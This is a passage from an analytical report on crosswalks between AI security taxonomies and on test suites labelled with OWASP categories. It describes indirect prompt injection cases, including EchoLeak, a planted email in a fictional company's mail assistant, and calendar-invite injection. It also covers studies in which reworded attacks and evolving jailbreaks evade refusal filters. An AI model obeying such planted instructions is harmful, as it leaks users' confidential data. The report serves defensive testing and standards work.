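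A "supports" link works when the goal is something the company wants. The company wants to prevent prompt injection, so a link stating that "access control supports prompt injection" would make no sense. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not let someone studying the risks of a technology map its components to catalogued threats and countermeasures. They suggest that anyone who needs a new style contact NIST first. A mapper can often avoid the problem by rewriting the threat as a goal, such as "strangers cannot obtain customer records through the assistant". An access check supports that goal.

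Links to legal duties are the easiest to misread. One entry can support another "in whole or in part", so a link between injection tests and a duty to secure a system may be correct even if the tests contribute very little to meeting that duty. It would also be correct if the assistant failed every test. A vendor who maps a test to an article of a law shows that the test is relevant to the article, but not that the customer complies with it.

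### The theft in four documents

The theft of the furniture company's customer records belongs in at least one category of each document. The table pairs categories that fit the theft and compares their meanings. Another mapper could reasonably judge some of the pairs differently.

| Category A | Category B | Relationship of A to B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP 2026: Prompt Injection | ATLAS: LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Superset of | The OWASP entry also covers direct injection |
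| ATLAS: LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | NIST: Indirect Prompt Injection (.015) | Equal to or subset of | ATLAS has a separate entry for triggered injection |
| OWASP 2026: Sensitive Information Disclosure | NIST: Compromising connected resources (.039) | Superset of | The OWASP entry also covers leaks from other places, and leaks without an attacker |
| OWASP 2026: Excessive Agency | CWE-862: Missing Authorization | Intersects with | A missing check can give a model too much power, but each problem can occur without the other |
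| OWASP 2026: Prompt Injection | CWE-1427: Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting | None of the five | The weakness makes the attack possible |

The relationship between the ATLAS and NIST entries for indirect injection depends on whether ATLAS's sub-techniques can overlap. If an injection set off by an incoming email counts only as triggered, ATLAS's indirect entry is narrower than NIST's. If it also counts as indirect, the two entries are probably equal. A mapper who writes "equal" is assuming that the sub-techniques can overlap, which MITRE hasn't decided. A link that doesn't state the type of relationship would hide this ambiguity.

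OWASP calls Excessive Agency a risk, but it describes a state of the application, much as a weakness does. This makes it easier to compare with CWE-862, a weakness, than the different labels suggest. Prompt Injection describes something that happens to the application, so comparing it with CWE-1427 means comparing an event with a weakness that allows it. A crosswalk can still usefully link the two, as long as readers don't treat them as equivalent.

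### EchoLeak and its official description

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a real attack similar to the theft. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and files. An attacker sent an employee an email with instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak confidential data through the address of an image, as Gemini did in the GeminiJack attack. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

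Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, which is officially described in one sentence as AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network.

The sentence gives a technique and a result but leaves out the email. A reader with only this description couldn't choose between direct and indirect injection in ATLAS, or between .018 and .015 in NIST's index. The weakness is also unclear, because "command injection" could mean CWE-77 or the narrower CWE-1427. Only a reader who knew about the email would think of MITRE's advice to consider another weakness when a third party supplied the prompt.

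The description also leaves out the image, which is why EchoLeak falls under OWASP's Improper Output Handling. That entry doesn't apply to the theft from the furniture company, because the assistant mailed the records out. The two attacks share OWASP's top two entries and both of NIST's identifiers, but removing the assistant's permission to send mail would have stopped the theft and not EchoLeak.

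### OWASP's two mappings

OWASP published two sets of links within a month. Appendix A of its 2026 list connects the ten risks to nine outside frameworks and taxonomies, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The OWASP GenAI Security Project also maps the ten risks to its separate list of risks for agents.

The second set, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), is much larger. Published on 1 September, it links 51 entries from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. If every entry were linked to every framework, there would be 1,275 links to check, and more if some entries needed several controls.

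Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who leads OWASP's work on data security for generative AI, created the crosswalk and leads the project. Outsiders can propose changes. An earlier release, version 2.0.0, had 41 entries from three lists: ten risks for LLM applications, ten for agents and 21 for data security. According to *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, every file shows which controls from a given framework address a given vulnerability.

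That question suits a framework of controls, but the release also had files for ATLAS, CWE and the AI Act. An ATLAS technique is a way of attacking a vulnerability rather than addressing it, a CWE entry gives a possible cause, and an article of the AI Act imposes an obligation. Users can probably work out what a link means from the file they are reading, but software that combines the files can't unless someone records the type of each link.

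Version 2.0.0 also gave inconsistent counts of its frameworks. The package description gave 17, the introduction gave 20, and the table of source lists gave 23 for the LLM list. Much of the difference comes from counting rules, since some documents, such as the STRIDE method of threat modelling, have a file for only one of the three lists. A company that reports coverage of "all frameworks in the OWASP crosswalk" should therefore state the version and the number of frameworks.

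The project's website offers a coverage score in 60 seconds. Users select the frameworks they already implement and see the gaps. They can also upload results from testing tools as a check. Without those results, the score is based on what a company says it has in place. The furniture company could get a good score by selecting a standard it follows for its office network, even if nobody had applied that standard to the mail assistant.

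An automatic check in the repository covers each file's sections, links and counts. It can find missing entries and broken web addresses, but not controls that are unrelated to the risk next to them. The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping* describes an error of this kind. The company sells crosswalks and found the error in its own data, so the account is partly an advertisement. C5, a German standard for cloud services, has a criterion called "Access to cloud customer data", which requires the provider to tell customers within 72 hours that someone has accessed their data. Mappers had linked it to rules restricting access in eight other frameworks. A firm that relied on those links might restrict access and still have no procedure for telling customers about it.

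Scarfone and colleagues recommend that mappers record a reason for each link and that other experts review a sample before the main work begins. Both steps would help here. A written reason for the C5 links would have had to mention what the criterion requires, making the mistake hard to miss.

A mapping still needs such a review even if it appears on an official website. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists mappings that users have made to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI. A listed mapping must reflect the framework accurately, be free to use and not advertise anything. But a listing does not mean that NIST endorses the other document or that either document covers all of the other.

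### Links that do not chain

Both OWASP mappings are centred on OWASP's own entries, so a reader going from ATLAS to NIST might follow one link from ATLAS to OWASP and another from OWASP to NIST. This can connect two different attacks. For example, ATLAS's direct prompt injection and NIST's indirect prompt injection both link to OWASP's Prompt Injection. Following the two links would connect direct injection to indirect injection, although they enter the application by different routes and need different tests.

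The same thing happens with categories that only overlap. Suppose the furniture company's tester has recorded 20 attack patterns. Patterns 1 to 8 leak confidential data, patterns 6 to 15 use indirect injection, and patterns 14 to 20 run up computing costs. Leaks and indirect injection share three patterns, and indirect injection and high costs share two. Leaks and high costs share none, but software that followed untyped links from one category to the next would count the eight leak tests as tests for OWASP's Unbounded Consumption.

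If mappers state the type of each link, readers can work out which conclusions are safe. The rules in the table follow from set theory, provided no category is empty.

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to | Any relationship | A has the same relationship to C as B has |
| Subset of | Subset of | A is a subset of C |
| Subset of | Not related to | A is not related to C |
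| Superset of | Intersects with | A and C overlap |
| Subset of | Superset of | Nothing |
| Subset of | Intersects with | Nothing |
| Intersects with | Intersects with | Nothing |

In the link from direct to indirect injection through OWASP, direct injection is a subset of the OWASP entry, and the OWASP entry is a superset of indirect injection. This combination is likely to be common when the middle document has only ten broad entries and the documents on either side have many narrow ones.

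Even the safe rules apply only when all the links rest on the same rationale. They don't apply if one mapper compared wording and the next compared effects. "Supports" links are even less predictable. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C, because each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions. A claim about ATLAS and NIST is safer if it rests on a direct comparison of their entries.

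### Numbers that changed their meaning

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, and the 2026 edition reordered eight of the ten, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Only LLM01 and LLM02 still refer to the same risks as in 2025. LLM06 referred to Excessive Agency in 2025 and now refers to Unbounded Consumption.

Version 2.0.0 of the crosswalk used the 2025 numbers. In one place it linked reconnaissance, the stage at which an attacker explores a system, to LLM07, which made sense because LLM07 was then System Prompt Leakage. In the 2026 list, LLM07 is Misinformation, so a reader using that list might think the mapping was careless.

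The effect on a coverage figure is harder to spot. Suppose the furniture company has tests labelled 01, 02, 05, 06 and 07 under the 2025 list.

| Number | What the company tested (2025) | What a reader of the 2026 list would think it tested |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| 02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| 05 | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
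| 06 | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| 07 | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |

Coverage is five out of ten on either reading, so the total does not reveal a problem. But the company would believe it had tests for poisoning, runaway costs and misinformation when it had none. It might also pay for new tests of Excessive Agency when it already had some.

Updating the labels by hand can make matters worse. Someone might replace every 03 with 04, then every 04 with 05, and continue through the list in numerical order. Supply Chain would become 04, the same number as Data and Model Poisoning, and both would then change to 05 and later to 10. Four different categories would end up as 06 and three as 07. Converting all the numbers at once, from a table of old and new values, avoids this problem.

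Writing the year with each number, as Invicti does with "LLM01:2026", prevents most of this confusion, but it doesn't help when a category's scope changes. OWASP widened Prompt Injection without changing its number or name, and according to Invicti it now also covers injections that persist in a model's memory. The 2025 entry is therefore a subset of the 2026 entry, so tests written for the 2025 entry may cover less of the new one. System Prompt Leakage is likewise a subset of its successor, Hidden Context Exposure.

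Scarfone and colleagues recommend their set relationships for comparing two editions of the same standard. Comparing two editions of the OWASP list this way would take a table of ten rows, and testers could use it to see which of their old tests still cover a whole entry.

### Formal standards and the law

ISO/IEC 27090, which deals with security threats to AI systems, is guidance. It can help a company decide what to test, but a company can't pass or fail it. ETSI's European Standard EN 304 223, developed from its technical specification TS 104 223, sets more demanding baseline requirements for AI security. Developers must analyse the threats to a system and test its security before release. An auditor can check whether the furniture company did these things, but would need something else, such as a list of attack categories, to judge whether the tests were any good.

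Article 15 of the AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. Developers must take measures, where appropriate, against attacks that include poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err.

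Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but its general wording fits instructions planted by a stranger well. It fits an injection typed by the company's own clerk less clearly, because the clerk is an authorised user and arguably not a third party. A crosswalk that links OWASP's entire Prompt Injection category to Article 15 leaves this legal question unaddressed.

The article probably doesn't apply to the mail assistant, because answering questions about late deliveries isn't a high-risk use under the Act. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. If the company used the same model to rank job applicants, that system would normally count as high-risk. The duty therefore depends on what a system is for, which a table of attacks doesn't record.

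Legal links also go out of date. Version 2.0.0 of the OWASP crosswalk included a checklist for complying with the AI Act by August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A company that followed the old checklist would have prepared too early, which is less harmful than preparing too late, as could happen if the next change makes a deadline earlier.

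If a company follows a harmonised standard, and the EU has published a reference to that standard in its Official Journal, the Act presumes that the company's system meets the requirements the standard covers. Neither OWASP nor a vendor can create this presumption by linking a test to Article 15.

These documents also share contributors. The founder of the OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP guide to AI security, works on ISO/IEC 27090 and the AI Act standards, according to the guide's *AI Security Overview*. This overlap probably makes the documents easier to map to one another, but it also makes agreement between them weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same categories independently.

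### Would two mappers agree?

A crosswalk is more trustworthy if two people working independently produce the same links from the same entries. The nearest evidence comes from sorting prompts. Shen and colleagues' labellers agreed almost perfectly on whether a prompt was a jailbreak, but GPT-4's labels for the technique a prompt used often differed from the HackAPrompt team's. Relating two broad categories is probably harder than either task, because the mapper has to consider every attack each category might contain.

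Measured agreement between mappers depends heavily on whether the denominator includes pairs that neither of them linked. Suppose two people compare OWASP's ten risks with 101 ATLAS techniques, which gives 1,010 pairs. Each person links 40 pairs, but only 20 of these are the same. They agree on those 20 and on the 950 pairs that neither of them linked, so their agreement is 970 out of 1,010, or 96%. If the denominator includes only the 60 pairs that at least one of them linked, their agreement is 20 out of 60, or a third.

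Cohen's kappa measures agreement more realistically because it corrects for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For these two mappers it is about 0.48, too low for a vendor to rely on either person's table alone. Agreement would probably be even lower if they also had to state link types, since they could agree that two entries are related but disagree about how.

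OWASP could run such a test on a small part of its crosswalk. Reviewing one person's finished links, as Scarfone and colleagues suggest, takes less work, but a reviewer who has already seen an answer may be inclined to accept it. Some disagreements would also help the people who maintain the lists. Scarfone and colleagues point out that mapping can expose ambiguous wording and duplicate entries in the source documents. For example, if two careful mappers can't agree whether ATLAS's indirect injection equals NIST's, MITRE may need to explain how indirect injection differs from triggered injection.

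## Test suites labelled with standard categories

A labelled test suite connects a category to something a tester can run, such as a prompt or a program that writes prompts, whereas a crosswalk connects one category to another. If the furniture company's tester runs such a suite against the mail assistant, the test report will show OWASP or ATLAS categories next to the results.

### Where tools attach the labels

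garak is an open-source scanner for language models, hosted by the chip company NVIDIA. Garak's reference documentation describes two main parts: probes, which send attacks to a model, and detectors, which examine the answers for signs that an attack worked. By default, according to NVIDIA, garak runs every probe it has and uses the detectors that each probe recommends.

The labels are tags stored on the probes and detectors. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, gives the example of a probe that checks whether a model will print the signature of a harmless antivirus test file. The probe has two tags, one for an information leak and one for an adversarial example. Tags can come from any taxonomy written in a common format called MISP, so one probe can carry labels from several lists. Tags are optional, and the sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* selects two probes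 and leaves both the tag filter and the reporting taxonomy empty.

With DeepTeam, an open-source tool from Confident AI, the tester instead starts by choosing a list of categories, such as the OWASP Top 10. DeepTeam then selects the vulnerabilities and attack methods that its developers have mapped to each entry. According to Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*, the tool covers more than 50 vulnerabilities and offers more than 20 attack methods. DeepTeam generates the attacks during the test, and a language model judges each answer as a pass or a fail. Two runs under the same label therefore use different attacks, so a tester who wants to repeat a test after a repair has to save the attacks.

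The tester also has to write a short function that passes each attack to the application and returns the answer. For the mail assistant, this function could enter the attack in the chat box, which tests what the clerk could do, or put it in the body of an incoming email, which tests what a stranger could do. Both results would appear under OWASP's Prompt Injection. In Confident AI's sample code, the function contains no model, only a placeholder that returns a fixed refusal and repeats the attack. DeepTeam could run its whole OWASP set against that placeholder, and every category would count as tested.

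Dreadnode's red-teaming platform gives each attack method a preset list of tags and adds them to every finding from that method. In the example in Dreadnode's *Compliance*, a model repeatedly writes and refines prompts to extract a system prompt. The finding gets four tags: System Prompt Leakage from OWASP, direct prompt injection from ATLAS, "input manipulation" from Google's Secure AI Framework and "Measure" from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

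That single attack would cover one of OWASP's ten risks (10%), one of the seven Google categories that Dreadnode lists (14%) and one of NIST's four functions (25%). The NIST figure is the least informative because the function covered, "Measure", is something a company does about its risks, so almost any test would count towards it. Dreadnode's denominators also need checking, because its example of a low OWASP score is 17%, or one category out of six, although the same page lists all ten.

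Another, potentially more important ambiguity is whether Dreadnode's coverage figure includes failed attacks. Dreadnode defines coverage as the share of categories tested, but its software attaches tags to findings. If a failed attack produces no finding, an application that resisted every attack would show zero coverage.

| Tool | What the tester runs | Where the label is attached | OWASP list |
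|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Probes paired with detectors | Each probe and detector | Depends on the tags |
| DeepTeam | Attacks generated during the test | The chosen list, whose entries map to vulnerabilities and attack methods | LLM list of 2025, agent list of 2026 |
| Dreadnode | Attack methods aimed at a stated goal | Each attack method, which passes its tags to findings | LLM list of 2025, and the agent list |

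DeepTeam and Dreadnode both document the 2025 list for LLM applications, which OWASP replaced in August 2026. Dreadnode writes the year beside each number, so readers can tell that its LLM06 means Excessive Agency.

### Two hundred prompts and full coverage

Suppose a suite has 200 prompts, each labelled with one OWASP category. Prompt Injection has 191 prompts, and the other nine categories have one each. All ten categories have a test, so coverage is 100%.

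If the mail assistant resists all 200, its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a vulnerable assistant can pass by luck. The usual way to express this uncertainty is to give the highest failure rate at which a clean result would not be surprising. An assistant that fails on a share p of all attacks in a category passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

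The bound is about 1.6% for 191 tests. For one test it is 95%, because an assistant that fails 95% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing a single test. So the coverage figure includes one category with fairly strong evidence and nine with almost none.

| Clean tests in a category | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 191 | 1.6% |

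Spreading the 200 prompts evenly would put 20 in each category and lower the worst bound from 95% to 14%. Lowering the bound to 5% in every category would take 590 prompts. Pooling the results is no substitute for testing each category, because the overall bound of 1.5% from 200 clean tests applies to a mix that is more than 95% prompt injections.

Even the 1.6% is optimistic, because the formula holds only if the 191 prompts are a random sample of all the attacks the company cares about, and nobody has a list of those attacks to sample from. Suite makers choose prompts because they are well known, easy to write or successful against an earlier model, and attackers who adapt to a defence don't choose at random either.

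The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 191 prompts are variants of five templates, and the assistant treats all variants of a template alike, the tester has in effect run five tests, and the bound is 45%. Repeating a prompt doesn't help, because the extra answers give no information about other prompts in the category. NVIDIA's sample set-up asks for seven answers per prompt, and if all seven are clean, the bound on that one prompt's failure rate is about 35%.

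### Which defence gets the credit?

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) uses labelled tests to find out which kind of defence stops which OWASP risk. The tests run against four small servers that imitate LLM applications but contain no language model. The first has no defences. The second has only a refusal filter, which turns away messages that match any of eight patterns. The third has only budget controls, which cap the length of answers, permit a single model and limit each address to five requests per second. The fourth has both kinds of defence, removes credentials and personal data from messages, and requires authentication before it reveals its list of tools.

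A scanner attacked each server with 17 probes from five categories of the 2025 list. Maiorano finalized the probes before the first run so that nobody could adjust them to suit the results. One probe can produce several findings because the scanner tries it at several addresses on the server.

| 2025 category | Probes | No defences | Refusal filter | Budget controls | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
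| Prompt Injection | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive Agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System Prompt Leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All findings | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

Maiorano credits the refusal filter with addressing prompt injection and system prompt leakage, and the budget controls with addressing information disclosure and unbounded consumption. But the findings for injection and prompt leakage also fall to zero under the budget controls, which cannot recognise an attack. Maiorano traced this to the request limit. The scanner sends all its probes from one address, and the server rejects further requests once the scanner exceeds five in a second. The limit would not stop someone who sent one jailbreak and waited. The disclosure findings also disappeared because of the request limit.

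The three categories were the only ones in which the results differed from Maiorano's predictions. The paper counts them as misses by the scanner but advises practitioners not to pursue them, since no attack succeeded during the scan. That is reasonable for judging the scanner, but the application's owner would read that the application resists jailbreaks when it resists only those that arrive in quick succession. Ten repetitions of every scan gave identical counts, so repeating the scan would not have revealed the problem.

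The second part of the study tested whether rewording the attacks changes the results. Maiorano had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 60 attack templates from the same five categories five times each, keeping the intent and avoiding the original's trigger words. The refusal filter blocked 4 of the 20 original prompt injections (20%) and 5 of the 100 reworded ones (5%). For system prompt leakage, it blocked 2 of the 8 originals and none of the 40 reworded versions. It blocked nothing in the other three categories, with or without rewording.

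The filter removed every finding on six injection probes but blocked only 20% of a larger set of attacks, even before they were reworded. That result is more striking than the drop to 5% after rewording, which the paper emphasises. The comparison between the two tests is rough because they score success differently. Five of the six probes belong to attack families named in the filter's patterns, so the perfect score largely reflects the filter and the probes drawing on the same well-known jailbreaks.

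The test design also caused some of the later drop, since the filter matches words and Gemini was instructed to avoid them. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 rewordings to see whether they kept the original intent. The significance tests treat all 100 reworded injections as independent, although they come from 20 templates, so the evidence for the drop is weaker than the reported p-values of 0.04 and 0.02 suggest.

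Budget controls blocked none of the 60 original attacks and none of the 300 rewordings. The abstract describes this as resistance to rewording, with no drop in the share of attacks blocked, but that share was already zero. A cap on the length of answers doesn't depend on how an attacker phrases a request, but that follows from how the cap works, not from this experiment. In an earlier version of the test, budget controls appeared to block at least 98% of attacks. Maiorano found that the request limit was again responsible, slowed the requests down and published the correction.

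Maiorano also put the full set of defences in front of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got the same counts as with the filter alone. Maiorano cautiously concludes that the model's safety training added nothing measurable, but the test counted an answer as blocked only if it contained the filter's stock phrase or an error code. Gemini could have refused many of the remaining attacks in other words without changing the count.

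### A fixed library against evolving attacks

*AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, compares a fixed library of 279 attack prompts with attacks that change in response to the target. The library is divided into 13 files, each labelled with one or more categories of the 2025 OWASP list. Jannawar collected the prompts from hacking contests, an industry red-teaming competition and published research, and left out any that had no clear category.

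Jannawar built three versions of a chatbot. The basic one has a short system prompt with simple safety instructions. The hardened one has explicit instructions to resist injection and a list of keywords that trigger a refusal. The third adds to the hardened version a document store that includes some documents users should not be able to read. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer as a success for the attacker, a possible success or a failure. The percentages below combine successes and possible successes.

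| Category in the thesis | Prompts | Basic | Hardened | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection and System Prompt Leakage | 85 | 69.4% | 28.2% | 15.3% |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 52 | 46.2% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Improper Output Handling, general prompts | 30 | 50.0% | 20.0% | not run |
| Improper Output Handling, document prompts | 82 | not run | not run | 40.2% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 43.3% | 13.3% | 23.3% |

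Jannawar reports two overall rates for the basic chatbot. The main results give 39.8% of all 279 prompts, including 82 that did not apply because they need a document store. The appendix gives 56.3% of the 197 that did apply. Jannawar expected the misinformation prompts to serve as a control, with similar results on every version of the chatbot, but their rate fell by more than two thirds when the chatbot was hardened.

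The evolving attacks start from ten jailbreaks in the library. A program sends each one to the chatbot and scores the answer between 0 and 1, with 0.85 counting as a breakthrough. Of the score, 30% is for containing no phrases typical of a refusal, 25% is for patterns that look like leaked information, 20% is for signs of compliance, and the rest is for novelty, matches with patterns that the tester supplies, and length. The program keeps the best prompts, and GPT-4o rewrites them to improve on whatever scored badly.

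The thesis reports one run on each chatbot. All three runs reached a breakthrough, in three generations on the basic version, five on the hardened one and four on the one with documents. According to the abstract, evolved attacks break through targets "resistant to the full static library" within three to five generations.

No such target appears in the results. The fixed library succeeded 109 times against the basic chatbot, 34 times against the hardened one and 54 times against the one with documents. The ten starting jailbreaks also worked without any evolution, five times on the basic version and twice on each of the others. Jannawar mentions other targets that resisted everything in the library but gives no figures for them. So the runs show that the program can produce high-scoring attacks on chatbots that were already vulnerable. It is still unknown whether the program can break a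 chatbot that the library cannot.

The two kinds of attack also had different judges. Jannawar explains that keyword matching is a poor way to judge the fixed prompts because a model can leak a secret after a polite refusal or refuse in unexpected words, but the thesis still uses keyword rules to identify the breakthroughs. The GPT-4o judge did better, agreeing with human reviewers on 86 of 91 answers. The thesis claims that this judge never confused a success with a failure, but the accompanying table lists two answers that it called successes and the reviewers called failures.

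A smaller result supports adapting attacks more directly. Jannawar wrote ten prompts aimed at restricted documents, reviewed the results, and wrote ten more. Four of the first ten succeeded against the chatbot, and seven of the second ten succeeded against the same chatbot. With so few prompts, the difference could be chance. If it is real, it came from a person reading the answers, and coverage figures would not show it because both sets have the same OWASP label.

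Jannawar also compared the automated suite with an hour of manual testing on the hardened chatbot. The suite took about 18 minutes, reached all five of its categories and recorded 34 successes, while the manual session reached three categories and recorded 16. The manual tester worked from the same OWASP objectives, so the difference is better evidence that automation helps than that category labels do.

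### What the labels add

Labels make results easier to compare. In the thesis, adding a document store to the hardened chatbot coincided with fewer successful injections, but 40% of the new document attacks succeeded. An overall rate would have combined these two results. Reporting them by category shows the company where to look next.

The labels also help separate relevant findings from noise. Maiorano's scanner included older tests for ordinary web flaws alongside its LLM tests. It reported 40 LLM findings on the undefended server and none on the fully defended one, but total findings fell only from 78 to 37. The remaining 37 came from the web tests, and most were false alarms in which the scanner mistook a refusal for a successful attack.

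A fixed list of categories is perhaps most useful for showing what a test suite leaves out. Jannawar states that a tester who can only send prompts to a finished application cannot check for supply-chain problems or poisoned training data, and warns that any tool claiming full OWASP coverage this way overstates what it can do. Maiorano leaves out the same two categories for similar reasons. Together, the two studies have dedicated tests for seven of the ten OWASP categories.

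However, a test labelled with a standard category may still be weak or even irrelevant. Maiorano's tests for Excessive Agency check whether a stranger can read or probe the application's list of tools without authentication. The furniture company could put a password on that list, pass all three tests, and still have an assistant that will look up several hundred customers for anyone who writes in. For Unbounded Consumption, Jannawar sends short greetings at a fixed rate and records whether the server starts to reject them. This can reveal a missing or loose request limit, but it can't reveal the problem that the 2026 edition emphasises, a single request that takes a very large amount of resources to answer.

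The two studies disagree about Improper Output Handling. Jannawar gives this label to 112 of the 279 prompts, including requests for harmful advice, off-topic questions and attempts to reach restricted documents. Maiorano locates the flaw in the software that processes the model's answer, which fits OWASP's definition better, so testing for it requires a target with such software. At the furniture company, a proper test would check whether the clerk's screen fetches an image from an address in the assistant's answer, and none of the 112 prompts does that. A buyer who saw "Improper Output Handling: covered" would have to read the tests to learn that this check was missing.

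Software can also assign the wrong labels. An early version of Maiorano's program filed every information-disclosure finding under System Prompt Leakage. The error did not affect the total, but it distorted the figures for individual categories, which were the subject of the study.

### Reporting what nobody tested

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends that testers of agents set minimum coverage before they begin, including which parts of the system they will test, how deeply and with how many attacks. Afterwards, they should list the threat categories they did not test, because "coverage gaps are findings". Similarly, for document stores, the guide treats an untested route for adding documents as a finding, not as a reason to assume safety.

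The guide recommends starting from an existing collection of attacks, checking that it includes the known attack strategies, and adapting it to the application. Testers should then vary the wording, run each attack several times and, for agents, report how often it worked. They should use the same model, permissions and filters as in production. If the system reads material from outsiders, testers should deliver the attacks by the same route.

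Each attack should also have its own check for success where possible. In one of the guide's examples, which is similar to the mail assistant, a support ticket contains hidden instructions to fetch a password and put it in the reply. The check looks for a call to the password tool followed by any action that sends data out. The furniture company's tester could likewise check whether the assistant looks up any customer other than the sender and then sends mail. This check does not depend on what the assistant tells the clerk, which in the original theft was an accurate summary.

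A report along these lines might contain the following rows, with invented results.

| OWASP 2026 category | What the tester did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Sent 40 different messages and attachments through the mail server, five times each | Two messages worked, one in three tries and the other in one |
| Excessive Agency | Sent 12 requests directly to the lookup tool, without the model | One returned other customers' records |
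| Improper Output Handling | Put an image address in six draft answers | The clerk's screen fetched none of them |
| Supply Chain | Nothing | Untested; needs records from the model's supplier |
| Misinformation | Nothing | Untested; needs someone who knows the delivery data |

The company would score three out of five on these rows, lower than its 100% on the 200-prompt suite. But it would know which permission to remove first, which two messages to keep as regression tests, and whom to ask about the two untested categories.

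## The 2026 audit of benchmark coverage

The furniture company's tester could write "untested" beside two categories because there was a list to check against. In May 2026, four employees of the security company Palo Alto Networks checked public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests with a fixed method of scoring, in a similar way. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) builds a list of attacks from the research literature and examines which parts of it six well-known benchmarks cover. It finds large gaps, especially in attacks that make a service slow, expensive or unavailable. The paper's tables support this main finding but contradict several of its other claims.

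### From 932 papers to 507 leaves

The audit uses 932 research papers published between 2023 and April 2026, from a public database kept by Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for LLM applications. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper and listed every named attack on a model already in use. It found 6,366 mentions in 863 of the papers. Merging repeated mentions and alternative names left 2,521 "attack groups", each meant to be one distinct attack.

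Iyer and colleagues arranged the types of attack as a tree, in which broad branches such as jailbreaking divide into narrower ones and finally into leaves. Of the 507 leaves, 401 contain at least one attack from the papers. The researchers added the other 106 for attacks that were documented elsewhere or seemed possible. These additions were worthwhile. One covers instructions planted in a calendar invitation, which no paper in the collection mentioned but which were one of the routes into Gemini Enterprise in the GeminiJack flaw.

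People did very little of the sorting. Exact name matching placed 2.1% of the attack groups, and similar spelling placed another 2.7%. Gemini assigned the remaining 95.2%. The researchers checked 161 groups that fitted no leaf and dropped them.

Inconsistent naming made the work harder. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for jailbreak text published in the same paper as AdvBench, appears under 29 names in 376 papers. AutoDAN, another automated method, has 11 names in 259 papers. A tester who searches for one name will miss some of the evidence, and a collection sorted by name may list the same attack many times. Conversely, sixty leaves of the tree each hold ten or more different attacks, and the leaf for altered images holds 126.

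### STRIDE and the matrix

STRIDE is a checklist for anticipating how someone could attack a system. Its letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one should not have).

Iyer and colleagues use four of these as the attacker's possible targets. They match tampering to Safety and Alignment Bypass, elevation of privilege to System and Tool Hijacking, information disclosure to Information Exfiltration, and denial of service to Service Disruption. In their view, spoofing and repudiation do not apply to attacks on a running model.

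The targets are the rows of a matrix. Its six columns are techniques, defined by the defence that an attack gets around.

| Technique | Defence that the attack gets around |
|---|---|
| Instructional | The model's ranking of whose instructions come first |
| Persuasion and Deception | Safety training |
| Obfuscation | Filters on the input |
| Cross-Modal | Safety measures that work only on text |
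| Indirect Injection | The boundary between trusted instructions and outside content |
| Model Internals | Protections in the model's architecture and internal calculations |

Each of the 24 combinations of a target and a technique is a cell. In the top two rows, an attack is a safety bypass if it succeeds when the model produces harmful text, and hijacking if it succeeds when the model takes an action. The theft from the furniture company is harder to place, because the assistant took an action (sending mail) that disclosed information.

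The matrix leaves out several OWASP risks by design, so a benchmark could fill every cell and still miss much of the OWASP list. The matrix covers only attacks on a running model, which excludes Data and Model Poisoning during training and most of Supply Chain. Gemini found 414 types of training-phase attack in the same papers, almost as many as the 430 attack types in the tree. (The other 77 leaves are methods of finding attacks.) Cisco's taxonomy, by contrast, includes training-data poisoning and links it to both the OWASP entry and an ATLAS technique. The audit also leaves out Misinformation that no attacker caused, and it has no obvious place for Improper Output Handling, which is a flaw in the surrounding software.

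### How reliable is the sorting?

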